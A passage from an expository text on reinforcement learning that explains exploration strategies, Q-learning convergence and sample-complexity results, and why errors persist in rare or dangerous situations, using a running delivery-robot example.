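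The example is evidence against that particular bonus more than against the principle. With T = 1,000 and p = 0.1, Chen and colleagues' formula would add 0.90 instead of 0.16, so the action could still be chosen. The mistake would also reduce reward by only 0.01 per choice. Luong and colleagues instead aim to pick the right action at the end of a trial period, so they choose each new trial to reduce uncertainty about that final pick as much as possible.

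### A corridor that punishes one wrong step

When a reward lies many steps away, an agent may never find it by exploring at random, even if it explores often. Suppose a corridor has n steps and the only reward is at the far end. At each step, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses a similar chain, in which a wrong action ends the episode.

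If all estimates start at zero, they stay there until the agent first reaches the reward. Until then, a softmax agent chooses uniformly at random, as does an ε-greedy agent that breaks ties at random. With two actions at each step, the chance of n correct choices in a row is 1/2ⁿ, so the first success takes 2ⁿ attempts on average. That is 1,024 for ten steps, about a million for twenty, and about 10¹⁵ for fifty.

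A small reward for turning back makes the problem harder, because the wrong action then becomes the greedy one at every step. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 goes forward only 5% of the time, so it would need about 10¹³ attempts to take ten correct steps in a row.

An agent with optimistic starting values solves the original corridor easily. Suppose every estimate starts at 1, the step size is 1, and each return to the start ends an episode. A wrong action's estimate falls to 0 as soon as the agent tries that action, while the forward action's estimate stays positive because it bootstraps from optimistic estimates further along. The agent therefore makes each wrong choice at most once and reaches the end after at most n failures.

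This works because the optimism spreads backwards from states the agent hasn't reached. An agent that values only what it will learn from its next step may have nothing left to learn near the start, and so no reason to keep going. Osband and colleagues call methods deep exploration if they also count what an action will let the agent learn later. One example is UCB-VI, which Chen and colleagues analyse. It computes action values from an estimated model of the environment and includes the bonuses in those values, so the bonus for an untested action many steps away also raises the values of the actions that lead to it.

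Posterior sampling needs the same persistence. Osband and colleagues have the agent draw one complete set of plausible values and follow it greedily for a whole episode. If the agent drew new values at every step, it could head towards an uncertain reward and turn back halfway. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014), an earlier account of the method, also concludes that efficient exploration has to stay consistent over many steps.

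### When ε-greedy exploration is good enough

Despite the corridor example, ε-greedy exploration works well in many practical problems. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) investigate which ones in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. They study tasks with H steps per episode and an agent that refits its estimates to all its data before each episode, and they make three assumptions about the functions the agent can represent.

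- The functions include the optimal action values.
- For any estimates the agent can represent at the next step, it can also represent the Bellman targets computed from them.
- A measure of the functions' complexity, d, is finite. For a table, it is at most about the number of states times the number of actions.

How fast the agent learns then depends on what Dann and colleagues call the myopic exploration gap. Let π be the agent's current greedy policy and π′ a better one. For a table, the gap is the largest value, over all choices of π′, of

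( value of π′ − value of π ) / √c

where c is the smallest number, at least 1, such that neither policy takes any action in any state more than c times as often as the exploring agent does. The gap is large if a much better policy lies close to what the agent already does. For the robot, π′ always takes the lift and the exploring agent takes it 5% of the time, so c is 20 and the gap is 3/√20, or 0.67. In the corridor, c can be as large as (2/ε)ⁿ.

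Ignoring logarithmic factors, the agent uses a policy with a gap of at least g in at most on the order of H²d/g² episodes. Dann and colleagues also construct problems where ε-greedy exploration needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/g², so a better proof could not remove the 1/g² factor from the bound.

A grid where the shortest route to the goal takes 13 steps illustrates the result. If the only reward is at the goal, learning time can grow exponentially with the length of the route. If there are also small rewards every B steps, a random detour only has to reach the next reward, and the exponent falls from 13 to B. With two actions, ε = 0.1 and B = 3, the factor 1/g² falls from about 3 × 10¹⁷ to at most about 5 million. But if the small rewards lead away from the goal, the agent learns to follow them and gets stuck in the wrong corner.

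The theorem applies when ε is constant and the agent fits its data exactly. Training a neural network usually guarantees neither an exact fit nor that the first two assumptions about the functions hold.

Newer work comes closer to ordinary Q-learning, though only with tables. In *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) prove what they describe as the first regret bound for Q-learning with its standard update and no exploration bonus. When ε falls slowly and the greedy choice is slightly smoothed, regret over N steps grows no faster than roughly N^(9/10). For softmax, the bound depends on the smallest action gap in the problem and becomes nearly linear in N when that gap is small.

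A rate of N^(9/10) is slow, since halving the average loss per step takes about 1,000 times as many steps, compared with four times as many at the √N rate of the best optimistic methods. These are upper bounds, so Q-learning may do better than N^(9/10), and Singh and colleagues leave open whether it can match the N^(2/3) that ε-greedy agents achieve in bandits. The bound describes growth with N in a given environment, so it doesn't contradict the exponential increase in learning time as the corridor gets longer.

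*Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (Ju and Lan, 2025) distinguishes exploring actions from exploring states. An agent can choose a random action in its current state, but it can't choose which state to be in. Many earlier guarantees held only if the agent's policies reached every state often enough. Ju and Lan assume only that some optimal policy explores sufficiently. Under this assumption, their method, which adjusts a policy gradually instead of using Q-learning, needs a number of samples proportional to 1/(target error)², whether values are stored in a table or estimated as weighted sums of features. The guarantee may not apply if every optimal policy avoids large parts of the environment.

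### When a trial does lasting harm

All these guarantees assume that a bad trial causes a limited loss from which the agent can recover. In Dann and colleagues' setting, every episode starts in the same state. Singh and colleagues assume that the exploring agent can get from any state to any other. An action that destroys the agent or injures someone violates such assumptions, so a low regret bound is not evidence that exploring is safe.

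Suppose the robot has a third route, a loading chute that would wreck it. With ε = 0.1 and three actions, it takes the chute on one visit in 30, even if it correctly gives the chute a very low estimate. Its chance of surviving 100 visits is about 3%. UCB is no safer, because the agent begins by trying every action once. Softmax or posterior sampling could avoid the chute if the robot started with a very low estimate and little doubt about it. But if the robot started with the same beliefs about the lift, it would not discover that the lift is good. Without a trial or outside information, it can't tell a harmful action from one it underrates.

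In a simulator, an agent can test even low-rated actions without doing damage. However, the simulator contains only the dangers its designers knew about. An action that works well in reality can also do poorly in the simulator, and an agent that then acts greedily in the real world won't discover that the action was underrated.

Designers can also limit exploration to a set of actions they know to be safe. This protects the robot from the chute, but if the set contains only the stairs, the robot will lose 3 points on every trip. Enlarging the set takes knowledge that the agent can't safely gather by itself. A harmless action may also lead to a state with no safe way out, so the designers have to check sequences of actions as well as single ones.

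A softer version limits expected total harm. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes constrained problems, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping other expected totals, such as a measure of safety, above set levels. An expected total can stay within its limit even if a few runs end in disaster. The agent also has to estimate that total, and its estimate can be wrong in the same ways as any other value estimate.

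Advice from a person or another system can supply the missing information without a trial. A technician could tell the robot that the chute is dangerous and the lift is not. But the adviser has to know the answer and be available before the first dangerous choice. An agent that asks only when it is uncertain will also fail to ask when it is confident but wrong. Advice can also create the error that exploration is meant to correct. If the technician wrongly warned the robot against the lift and the robot always obeyed, it would take the stairs on every trip.

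## When the estimates are guaranteed to converge

Five lift rides are enough to correct the delivery robot's ranking, and ε-greedy exploration will eventually produce them. In a task with many states and random rewards, it is less obvious that repeated trials will correct every estimate, because each target includes another estimate that may also be wrong. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the estimates converge to the correct values under the following conditions.

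- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent keeps a separate estimate for each pair in a table.
- The probabilities of rewards and next states depend only on the current state and action, and they never change.
- Rewards are bounded, and γ is below 1.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the step sizes α₁, α₂, α₃, … on successive visits lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy

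α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

Every estimate Q(s,a) then converges to Q∗(s,a) with probability 1. Exceptions are conceivable, such as a run in which a fair coin lands heads forever, but their total probability is zero.

A step size of 1/(n + 1) on the nth visit meets both step-size conditions. The sum ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, while the squares of its terms add up to about 0.64. The agent may otherwise choose its actions in any way, including entirely at random, and successive updates don't have to come from one continuous run.

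### Why the errors shrink

A proof can start from the error recursion derived earlier,

new e(s,a) = (1 − α) e(s,a) + α [ noise + γ m(s′) ]

The error in the next state's maximum, m(s′), is never larger in size than the largest error in the table, so the errors shrink in rounds.

1. Bounded rewards and discounting keep the estimates within limits, so there is some number E that no error exceeds in size.
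2. The noise averages zero. Because the squared step sizes have a finite sum, its combined effect on each estimate fades away.
3. Apart from the noise, each visit moves the error towards a figure of size γE or less. Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, the error eventually gets as close to that range as we like.
4. After a finite time, every error therefore stays below the midpoint between γE and E. This midpoint becomes the new E, and the next round begins.

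With γ = 0.9, each round lowers the limit by 5%, so bringing it from 10 to below 0.1 takes 90 rounds. A round ends only when the slowest estimate meets the new limit. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) gives a nearly self-contained proof for readers who don't know the general theory that much of the literature relies on.

Watkins and Dayan proved convergence differently. They imagine writing each step of experience on a card and stacking the cards in order. To take an action, a player searches down from the top for a card with the same state and action. At each match, the player tosses a biased coin whose chance of heads is the step size used in that card's update. On heads, the player takes the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues the game with only the cards below it. On tails, the player keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom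 receives the agent's starting estimate.

The optimal values in this game are exactly Q-learning's current estimates. As the stack grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real environment, so its optimal values approach Q∗.

### What goes wrong without each condition

The purely greedy robot doesn't meet the condition on visits, and its estimate for the lift stays at 3. Watkins and Dayan concede that requiring infinitely many visits may seem demanding, but note that no method could guarantee finding an optimal policy with finitely many. If an agent tries an action only a limited number of times, all the results may happen to be unrepresentative.

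If the step sizes have a finite sum, the estimate can level off before it reaches the correct value. Suppose the robot takes the lift on every trip, with a step size of 1/(n + 1)² on the nth ride. The rides multiply its error by ¾, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and the product of all these factors is ½. The estimate therefore rises from 3 towards 5.5, well short of 8. If it had started at 1, it would level off at 4.5, and the robot would still rank the stairs first however many rides it took.

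If the squared step sizes have an infinite sum, noise may keep disturbing the estimates. With a constant step size, the thousandth reward moves an estimate as much as the first. The robot's estimates still converge with a constant step size of 0.1, because its rewards are fixed and there is no noise to average out.

Assuming that rewards are bounded rules out distributions with values so extreme that their averages never converge. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) assumes only that rewards have finite variance, which is a weaker condition but still enough.

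Probabilities that depend on something the agent can't observe cause a different problem. If the lift is slow in the mornings and the robot doesn't know the time, its estimate depends on when it happens to ride. The guarantee also depends on storing the values in a table, since Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly when the agent stores them in other ways.

Without discounting, the errors no longer have to shrink from one round to the next. Watkins and Dayan show that the estimates still converge if every run is bound to end. If the task never ends, the usual aim is the highest average reward per step. Chen and Nanda (2025) study this setting in *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*. Here, adding the same number to every value leaves Bellman's equation satisfied, so the agent can learn only the differences between values.

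Even the differences between the estimates generally end up wrong if the step size depends on the total number of steps rather than on the number of visits to each state and action. When the differences are right, the average temporal-difference error equals the average reward instead of zero, so the estimates that the agent updates more often drift faster than the rest. This makes the differences wrong again. With discounting, the average temporal-difference error at Q∗ is zero for every action, so unequal numbers of updates don't cause this drift.

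### Right estimates, right ranking, right behaviour

An agent may rank its actions correctly long before its estimates converge. After five rides, the robot's estimate for the lift is still almost 3 points too low, but it is already above the estimate for the stairs. Once every error stays below half the smallest gap between a best action and an inferior one, the greedy choice is always optimal, although that choice may keep switching between equally good actions. The agent doesn't know the gaps, so it can't tell when it has reached this point.

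The agent may also keep choosing badly after its ranking is right. A robot that chooses at random on every trip meets Watkins and Dayan's conditions on visits. Its estimates converge to 5 and 8, but it still earns an average of 6.5 points per trip when it could earn 8. With ε fixed at 0.1, it does better but still averages 0.15 points per trip less than it could.

SARSA's estimates depend on its behaviour, because its target matches Q-learning's only when the next action is greedy. It therefore converges to Q∗ only if the probability of a non-greedy choice approaches zero, but it must still make infinitely many such choices to keep testing every action.

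Singh and colleagues show that both are possible at once. They call such exploration GLIE, short for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", and prove that SARSA's estimates and behaviour then both converge to the optimum. The proof treats the difference between the two targets as an extra disturbance to Q-learning that fades to zero. An example of GLIE exploration is ε-greedy choice with

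ε = c / n(s)

where n(s) counts the visits to state s and c is between 0 and 1. Each exploratory choice becomes less likely than the last, but the probabilities have an infinite sum, so exploration never stops.

This can take a very long time. With c = 0.5, the robot's chance of taking the lower-rated lift on its nth visit is 0.25/n. It is certain to take the lift eventually, but the average wait for the first ride is infinite, and about 2.6% of such robots would still not have taken it after a million visits. Robots would average five rides only after about 270 million visits, compared with 100 visits when ε stays at 0.1.

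The delay is longer for an action in a state that the agent reaches only by exploring. If the robot had to make one exploratory choice to reach a state and another to test an action there, then in a billion visits to the entrance it would reach that state about five times and test the action an average of about 0.5 times.

If ε stays constant, SARSA learns values that take the continuing exploration into account, as it did in the cliff example. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example with γ = 0.9. In one state, going right is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9 if the agent never explores. If half the agent's actions are exploratory, going left is slightly better, at 58.8 against 58.6.

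An agent can also succeed without meeting the conditions, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Singh and colleagues point out that developers used greedy choice, with no deliberate exploration, to train Tesauro's backgammon program and systems for scheduling space shuttle work and controlling lifts.

### How many steps Q-learning needs

Convergence in the limit says nothing about how accurate the estimates are after a million steps. Chen and colleagues give a bound for an agent that follows a fixed policy and updates one estimate at a time. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the step size is constant but chosen to suit the length of the run. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of steps that is enough to bring every error below a target is

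1 / ( μ_min (1 − γ)⁴ × (target error)² ) + t_mix / ( μ_min (1 − γ) )

Here μ_min is the long-run share of steps spent on the least-visited state-action pair. The mixing time, t_mix, is roughly the number of steps until the agent's state hardly depends on where it started.

The mixing time affects only a starting period whose length barely depends on the target error. When the target error is small, the other term accounts for most of the required steps, so halving that error takes four times as many. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that term by 10,000. If the agent visits the least-visited pair once every 20,000 steps instead of once every four, the bound requires 5,000 times as many steps, even if the agent visits all the other pairs often. The bound covers the worst estimate in the table, which may hardly affect the agent's reward.

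A simpler proof by Chen and colleagues, for a simulator that updates every estimate in each round, shows where most of the powers of 1/(1 − γ) come from. Values can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so the noise in a target can be that large too. Over T rounds, the step size must be at least about 1/((1 − γ)T) for the agent to forget its starting errors, and the averaged noise is then about √(step size) times the noise in one target. Bootstrapping can multiply what remains by another 1/(1 − γ). Altogether the error is at most about

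1/(1 − γ) × 1/(1 − γ) × √( 1/((1 − γ)T) )

Solving for T gives 1/((1 − γ)⁵ × (target error)²). The exponent 5 is one too high because the noise can't be at its maximum everywhere. Chen and colleagues reduce the exponent to 4 by using the actual variance of the next state's value.

Q-learning doesn't achieve the best possible rate. It needs a number of samples proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁴, while a planner that estimates the transition probabilities from the same kind of data, then solves Bellman's equation for the estimated environment, needs a number proportional to 1/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.99, the difference is a factor of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. A better proof can't close this gap, because Chen and colleagues describe an environment with four states and two actions where Q-learning needs the larger number, whether its step size is constant or shrinks in the usual way.

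With only one action per state, the learner takes no maximum, and the same kind of learning achieves the best rate. Overestimation is the usual explanation for the difference. Chen and colleagues compare Q-learning with a learner that sees the same data but always uses an optimal policy's action in its targets. Q-learning's estimates never fall below that learner's, which limits the size of Q-learning's underestimates. The bound on overestimates is larger by a factor of √(1/(1 − γ)), which is 10 when γ = 0.99.

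Lee found the same asymmetry between upper bounds for a constant step size. In the four-state environment, the errors themselves can differ too. When γ is close to 1, the total error there exceeds the limit on underestimates, so with suitable step sizes the excess must come from overestimates.

Reusing data may narrow the gap. Watkins and Dayan observed that an agent that replays its stored experience indefinitely converges to the optimal values for the environment as estimated from that experience, which are the same values the planner computes. However, the agent has to store its experience, so it loses some of Q-learning's advantage of needing little memory.

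### When behaviour follows the estimates

Chen and colleagues' bound assumes a fixed policy, but most agents change their behaviour as they learn. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, analyse an agent that chooses uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise uses softmax with temperature τ. With a constant step size α, the average squared size of its largest error after k steps is at most

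3 × (largest starting error)² × (1 − αc₁)ᵏ + terms that shrink with α

The constant c₁ determines how fast the starting errors fade. It is proportional to (ε/A)^r, where A is the number of actions and r is roughly the number of steps it takes to get from any state to any other. ε/A is the lowest probability the agent can give to an action, and it is raised to the power r because getting to a particular state may take r unlikely actions in a row. With two actions, ε = 0.1 and r = 5, the guaranteed rate is 100,000 times lower than for an agent that always chooses at random.

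This is a worst case, in which the wrong action has the highest estimated value at every step. The number of samples needed still grows as 1/(target error)², as it does for a fixed policy, but in Nanda and Chen's simulations the estimates converged more slowly than with a fixed exploring policy.

In return, the agent's behaviour improves as it learns. Nanda and Chen bound its average squared loss by a term proportional to the squared error of the estimates, plus

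12ε²/(1 − γ)⁴ + a term proportional to τ²/(1 − γ)²

More exploration makes the estimates converge faster but raises these two terms. If ε and τ are fixed, the terms don't shrink with time, so the guarantee is only that behaviour ends up near the optimum. The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the ε term alone allows a loss of about 35, but no policy can be more than 20 worse than another.

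Ju and Lan also point out that if the agent has to lower ε in proportion to the target error, a bound of this kind grows at least as fast as 1/(target error)⁴.

The analysis does not cover exact ε-greedy choice, because the proof requires behaviour to change gradually with the estimates, and an ε-greedy agent switches its preferred action abruptly when two estimates cross. Softmax choice meets this requirement at any temperature above zero.

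### A one-way door

Nanda and Chen assume only that some policy would let the agent reach every state from every other state. The agent doesn't have to follow that policy. Because the agent gives every action some probability, it can take any route possible under that policy, so it keeps returning to every state.

A one-way door breaks this assumption. Suppose the robot starts in a depot whose door locks behind it when it leaves. Leaving gives a reward of 1, γ is 0, the step size is 0.1, and the robot's estimate for leaving starts at 0. The robot leaves once, which raises the estimate to 0.1, and cannot return to update it again. The error stays at −0.9 however much the robot explores outside.

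Nanda and Chen prove the general version with an environment that has one action per state, a reward of 1 everywhere and γ = 0. If some state can't be reached from another, there are starting estimates for which the largest error never falls below some positive number, whatever step sizes the agent uses.

The example shows that the estimates fail to converge, but each state has only one action, so the agent can't make a wrong choice. An error about the depot doesn't reduce the robot's reward once it has left for good. The error matters if the robot had a choice before leaving, such as a second door to a better building, because it would have had to choose with almost no experience and couldn't correct a mistake later.

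Resetting the robot to the depot after each run removes the problem, because it then returns there repeatedly. Watkins and Dayan's theorem allows these resets, since the next update may start from any state.

### Constant step sizes when rewards change

If rewards change, the true values change too, and estimates that have settled on the old values become wrong. Suppose the robot has taken the lift 1,000 times at a reward of 8, and then the lift slows down and gives only 3. The robot should switch to the stairs, which are worth 5. The table shows how many more rides it takes before the lift's estimate falls below 5. It also shows the estimate's typical error before the change if rewards had been noisy, as a fraction of the noise's standard deviation.

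| Step size | Rides before switching | Typical error from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 23% |
| 0.01 | 92 | 7% |
| 1/n on the nth ride | 1,501 | 3% |

With a step size of 1/n, the delay grows in proportion to the robot's past experience, so after 10,000 rides it would last about 15,000 more. With a constant step size, the delay doesn't depend on how long the robot has been running, but the error from noise never disappears. In this example, that error is 0.23, which rarely matters when the actions differ by 2 or 3 points. It would matter if the actions were nearly equal or the rewards much noisier.

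A constant step size helps only with actions the robot still takes. Suppose the robot has avoided a faulty lift for 1,000 visits when someone repairs it. If ε is 0.5/n, the expected number of rides after the repair reaches one only after about 54,000 more visits. With ε fixed at 0.1, it would take 20. Singh and colleagues note that an agent whose exploration fades can end up behaving optimally but adapts more and more slowly, while an agent that keeps exploring stays adaptable but never behaves quite optimally.

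## Why errors last in rare situations

The convergence theorems require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and the least-visited state-action pair limits how fast the estimates converge. A real agent stops after a finite number of steps, and some situations come up so rarely that their estimates can still be wrong when it stops.

A state, such as the blocked entrance, is rare if the environment seldom produces it. An action can be rare in a common state because the agent seldom chooses it, as with the underrated lift at the usual entrance. A common action can also have a rare outcome. For example, suppose the usual entrance also has a ramp, which earns the robot 10 points but carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of an accident that loses the robot 1,000 points.

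The table shows how long the robot waits on average for one relevant observation if it explores with ε = 0.1 and chooses between two actions at a time.

| What is rare | Example | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| A state | The blocked entrance | 1,000 trips |
| An action | The lift at the usual entrance, while the stairs look better | 20 trips |
| An outcome | An accident on the ramp | 1,000 ramp rides |

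The robot can shorten the wait for a neglected action by exploring more, but this doesn't change how often the entrance is blocked or the odds of an accident on any one ride. The waits multiply when several rare events must happen together. If the lift at the blocked entrance broke down once in 1,000 rides, and the robot rode it only when exploring, it would make about 20 million trips before it saw one breakdown.

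### Waiting for the blocked entrance

At either entrance, the ε-greedy robot needs about 100 visits to take the five lift rides that correct its ranking. Those visits take about 100 trips at the usual entrance and about 100,000 at the blocked one. At 50 trips a day, the robot would correct the error at the usual entrance in two days and the error at the blocked entrance in five and a half years.

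The robot's expected loss before correction is 285 points at each entrance. It loses an average of 2.85 points per trip at the usual entrance and 0.00285 at the blocked one. Correction takes 1,000 times as long at the blocked entrance because the robot encounters that situation so rarely, but the average loss per trip is smaller by the same factor.

If the robot's owner scraps it after 10,000 trips, the robot will have encountered the blocked entrance about ten times. It will almost certainly still prefer the stairs there, but it will have lost only about 28 points in total because of the mistake.

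The balance changes if more is at stake in the rare state. If every reward and estimate at the blocked entrance were 1,000 times as large, the robot would still need five rides, but it would lose 285,000 points before completing them. Its loss per trip would then be as high as at the usual entrance, and the losses would continue for 1,000 times as long.

Better exploration only partly solves this problem. With the UCB bonus described earlier, the robot completed its five rides by its eleventh visit to the blocked entrance, but eleven visits still take about 11,000 trips.

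### Rare outcomes of common actions

The ramp is worth 10 − 1 = 9 points on average, so it is better than the lift. Suppose many robots each take the ramp 500 times and average their rewards. About 61% of them (0.999⁵⁰⁰) have no accident and rate the ramp at 10. About 30% have one accident, which lowers their average reward by 2 points, so they rate it at 8. The other 9% have more accidents and rate it at 6 or lower. The estimates average 9 across all the robots, but no single robot can have an estimate of 9 after 500 rides.

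The majority's overestimate lasts even though these robots keep taking the ramp. Trying an overrated action corrects its value on average, but here the correction comes entirely from the one ride in 1,000 that ends in an accident. The overestimate does no harm as long as the ramp is the best route. If the ramp earned 8.5 points on an ordinary ride, it would be worth 7.5 on average, and a robot that had not yet had an accident would still prefer it to the lift. Compared with taking the lift, that robot would lose an average of 500 points by its first accident.

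When an accident happens, a robot with a constant step size overreacts. With α = 0.1, one accident lowers the ramp's estimate by 100, from 10 to −90, although the risk reduces the ramp's true value by only 1. A greedy robot then always takes the lift, as in the hot stove effect. An ε-greedy robot that chooses between the ramp and the lift needs 38 ramp rides without an accident to bring the ramp's estimate back above 8, which takes about 760 visits. By then, taking the lift has lost it about 720 points.

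With a step size of 0.001, an accident would lower the estimate by only 1, and the robot would keep using the ramp unless it had several accidents close together. But it would learn more slowly in every situation. For example, it would need 511 lift rides, instead of five, to find out that the lift is better than the stairs.

Rare gains produce the opposite error. If an action usually gives no reward but gives 1,000 once in 1,000 tries, most learners underrate it after 500 tries, and a greedy learner has usually abandoned it long before then. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) considers a related problem in training generative models. Two models can have the same average reward even though only one sometimes produces an excellent result, which matters if users can draw many samples and keep the best. A more accurate estimate of the average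 would not help, so the method changes the goal of training by giving rare high rewards more weight.

### How many trials a rare probability needs

An agent that estimates a probability p by counting how often the event occurs will most likely report zero if p is small compared with one over the number of trials. *Safe Start* (2026) gives this as the basic difficulty of measuring extreme risks. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, state how many independent trials are needed for a given relative error:

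number of trials > (1 − p) / ( p × (relative error)² )

Estimating the ramp's accident rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100,000 rides. Estimating a probability of one in a billion with the same relative error takes about 10¹¹ trials.

Real systems can fall in this range. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a robot policy that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, so collecting 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs on average. At that rate, a test of 50 runs would have less than a 2% chance of showing any failure.

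An agent may not need such precision to act well. The ramp and the lift differ by 1 point, and about 4,000 rides reduce the typical error in the ramp's average to half a point. If the action gap were larger, the agent would need fewer rides.

### When rare errors matter

The performance difference lemma weights each mistake by how often the agent visits the state where the mistake occurs, so neglecting rare errors seems justified. The robot loses an average of 0.003 points per trip by taking the stairs at the blocked entrance, and 0.15 points, 50 times as much, by continuing to explore at the usual entrance.

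That comparison fails when rarer situations have proportionally higher stakes. A self-driving car encounters lane markings far more often than people in the road, but its choices around people matter more. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that safety-critical events are hard to handle because they are rare and because driving situations vary in so many ways. Even after millions of test miles, there can therefore be a seemingly endless number of dangerous scenarios that a car has never encountered.

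A rare state can also become common. Suppose that after 10,000 trips, when the robot has seen the usual entrance blocked only about ten times, building works block it on every trip. With ε fixed at 0.1, the robot loses about another 260 points over some 90 trips and then takes the lift. If ε had instead been falling as 0.5/n, where n counts all the trips so far, the robot would make about 540,000 more trips before it could expect even one lift ride, much as with the repaired lift.

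An error in a rare state's estimated value can also affect other estimates. Bootstrapping scales the error by how often that state follows, so a state that follows once in 1,000 visits usually adds little. The effect can be larger when the state is rare only because the agent avoids it. Suppose the robot starts at a depot, where it can cross a courtyard or take the hallway to the usual entrance. Crossing the courtyard earns 2 points and always leads to the blocked entrance, so with γ = 0.9 this route is worth 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2, while the hallway is worth 7.2. If the robot still rates the blocked entrance at 5 instead of 8, it values the courtyard at only 6.5 and takes the hallway.

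The robot then loses 2 points on every trip because of an error in a state it hardly ever sees. The lemma is still correct, since it attributes this loss to the choice at the depot, which the robot makes on every trip. But how often the agent visits a state under its current policy isn't a reliable guide to how much reward it loses from an error there.

### Neural networks trained on skewed experience

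Average scores can hide failures in rare situations, because these situations are usually as rare in testing as in training. Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a simulated room with three objects, one of which the agent had to lift. They drew the objects from a set of 50, with the chance of the kth most common object proportional to 1/k³. The most common object comes up in 83% of draws, while the ten rarest together come up about once in 11,000.

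A standard agent almost always succeeded when objects appeared at the same frequencies as in training. Its success rate was 65% when all 50 objects were equally likely and 59% when only the ten rarest appeared, compared with 33% for guessing. In a navigation task with rare maps as well as rare targets, the same agent's success rate fell from 85% on the training distribution to 24% on the rarest combinations.

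Chan and colleagues expected the agent's own choices to make the problem worse, so they compared it with a classifier that learned a similar object-recognition task from labelled images. The agent scored 66% on the rarest objects and the classifier 64%, so skewed data alone could explain the poor results in that task. They suggest that the agent's choices may still have done some harm, offset by the advantage of seeing each object from several angles as the agent moved.

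Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments*, gave a similar agent a memory that kept rare states longer. They identified these states without labels, by how slowly the network learned to recognise altered copies of the same image. In a smaller version of the navigation task, accuracy on the rarest combinations rose from 0% to 25%. However, there were only four such combinations, so the gain corresponds to learning one of them, and a memory with no preference for rare states did equally well. Across all combinations, the preference raised accuracy from 52% to 66%. It also helped in the rarest cases of a new 3D task, with 56% accuracy compared with 43% for ordinary memory and 33% for no memory.

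### How a good policy makes danger rare

An agent that learns to avoid a danger stops collecting data about it. This is harmless if the agent stores its estimates in a table, because the estimate for the dangerous action stays as it was after the last visit. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes how an agent that uses a neural network can instead forget the danger and repeat the mistake.

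1. Early accidents teach the network to give dangerous actions low values.
2. The agent avoids those actions, so its new data contain hardly any accidents.
3. Training continues on the safe data. Because the network computes all its estimates from shared parameters, the estimates for dangerous actions can drift upwards.
4. Once a dangerous action has the highest estimate, the agent takes it, has an accident and learns to avoid it again.

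The last step is ordinary corrective feedback, in which acting on an overestimate produces the data that lower it. Here each correction requires another accident. Making the penalty for accidents larger doesn't prevent the cycle, because the penalty has no effect once the accidents have left the replay buffer. Keeping every transition doesn't solve the problem either. If 1,000 accidents lie among 100 million stored transitions, only about one in 3,000 random batches of 32 will include an accident.

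Lipton and colleagues built a game to show the effect. A player stands on a hill, earns more reward the higher it stands, and dies if it steps off the edge. The best policy is to go up when below a certain height and down when above it. DQN, the standard neural-network version of Q-learning, quickly learned to avoid the edge, but with further training it ended up always going up. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, DQN kept failing at a steady rate.

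Their remedy is a second network, F, that predicts the chance of a catastrophe within the next few steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, which are stored separately, and the dangerous ones are few enough to keep permanently. The agent subtracts λF(s′) from its Q-learning target, where λ sets the size of the penalty. In the hill game, every agent with this penalty stopped dying within 14 runs. The penalty raised scores in three Atari games, but in one of them the agent lost lives about as often as before.

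The method assumes that someone can recognise a catastrophe after it has happened and that the best policy rarely comes near one. If the best policy spends a fraction p of its time in the danger zone and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a perfect predictor reduces the average reward per step by at most λp. The hill game used λ = 40, so this guarantee is useful only if p is below 2.5%.

A more recent experiment shows the role of the replay buffer, although the agent stopped meeting old situations because the experimenters changed the task, not because it avoided them. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on a series of parking manoeuvres, with 500,000 steps each. An agent with a buffer of one million steps kept its first skill through the second task, then lost it as new data replaced the old. The paper's likely explanation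 is that the agent had been practising both tasks on data stored in the buffer.

Forgetting isn't inevitable. *ASH* (2026), a study of an agent that learned to play Pokémon Emerald, reports that when the final version of the agent restarted the game, it passed the early stages faster than it had during training. However, these stages were ordinary parts of the game, not dangers that the agent had learned to avoid.

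### Making rare events common in a simulator

If developers have a simulator, they can produce rare events more often and correct for the change. This is importance sampling. Suppose an event has true probability p and the simulator produces it with probability q. The learner multiplies each target by a weight, which is

p/q if the event occurs, and (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't

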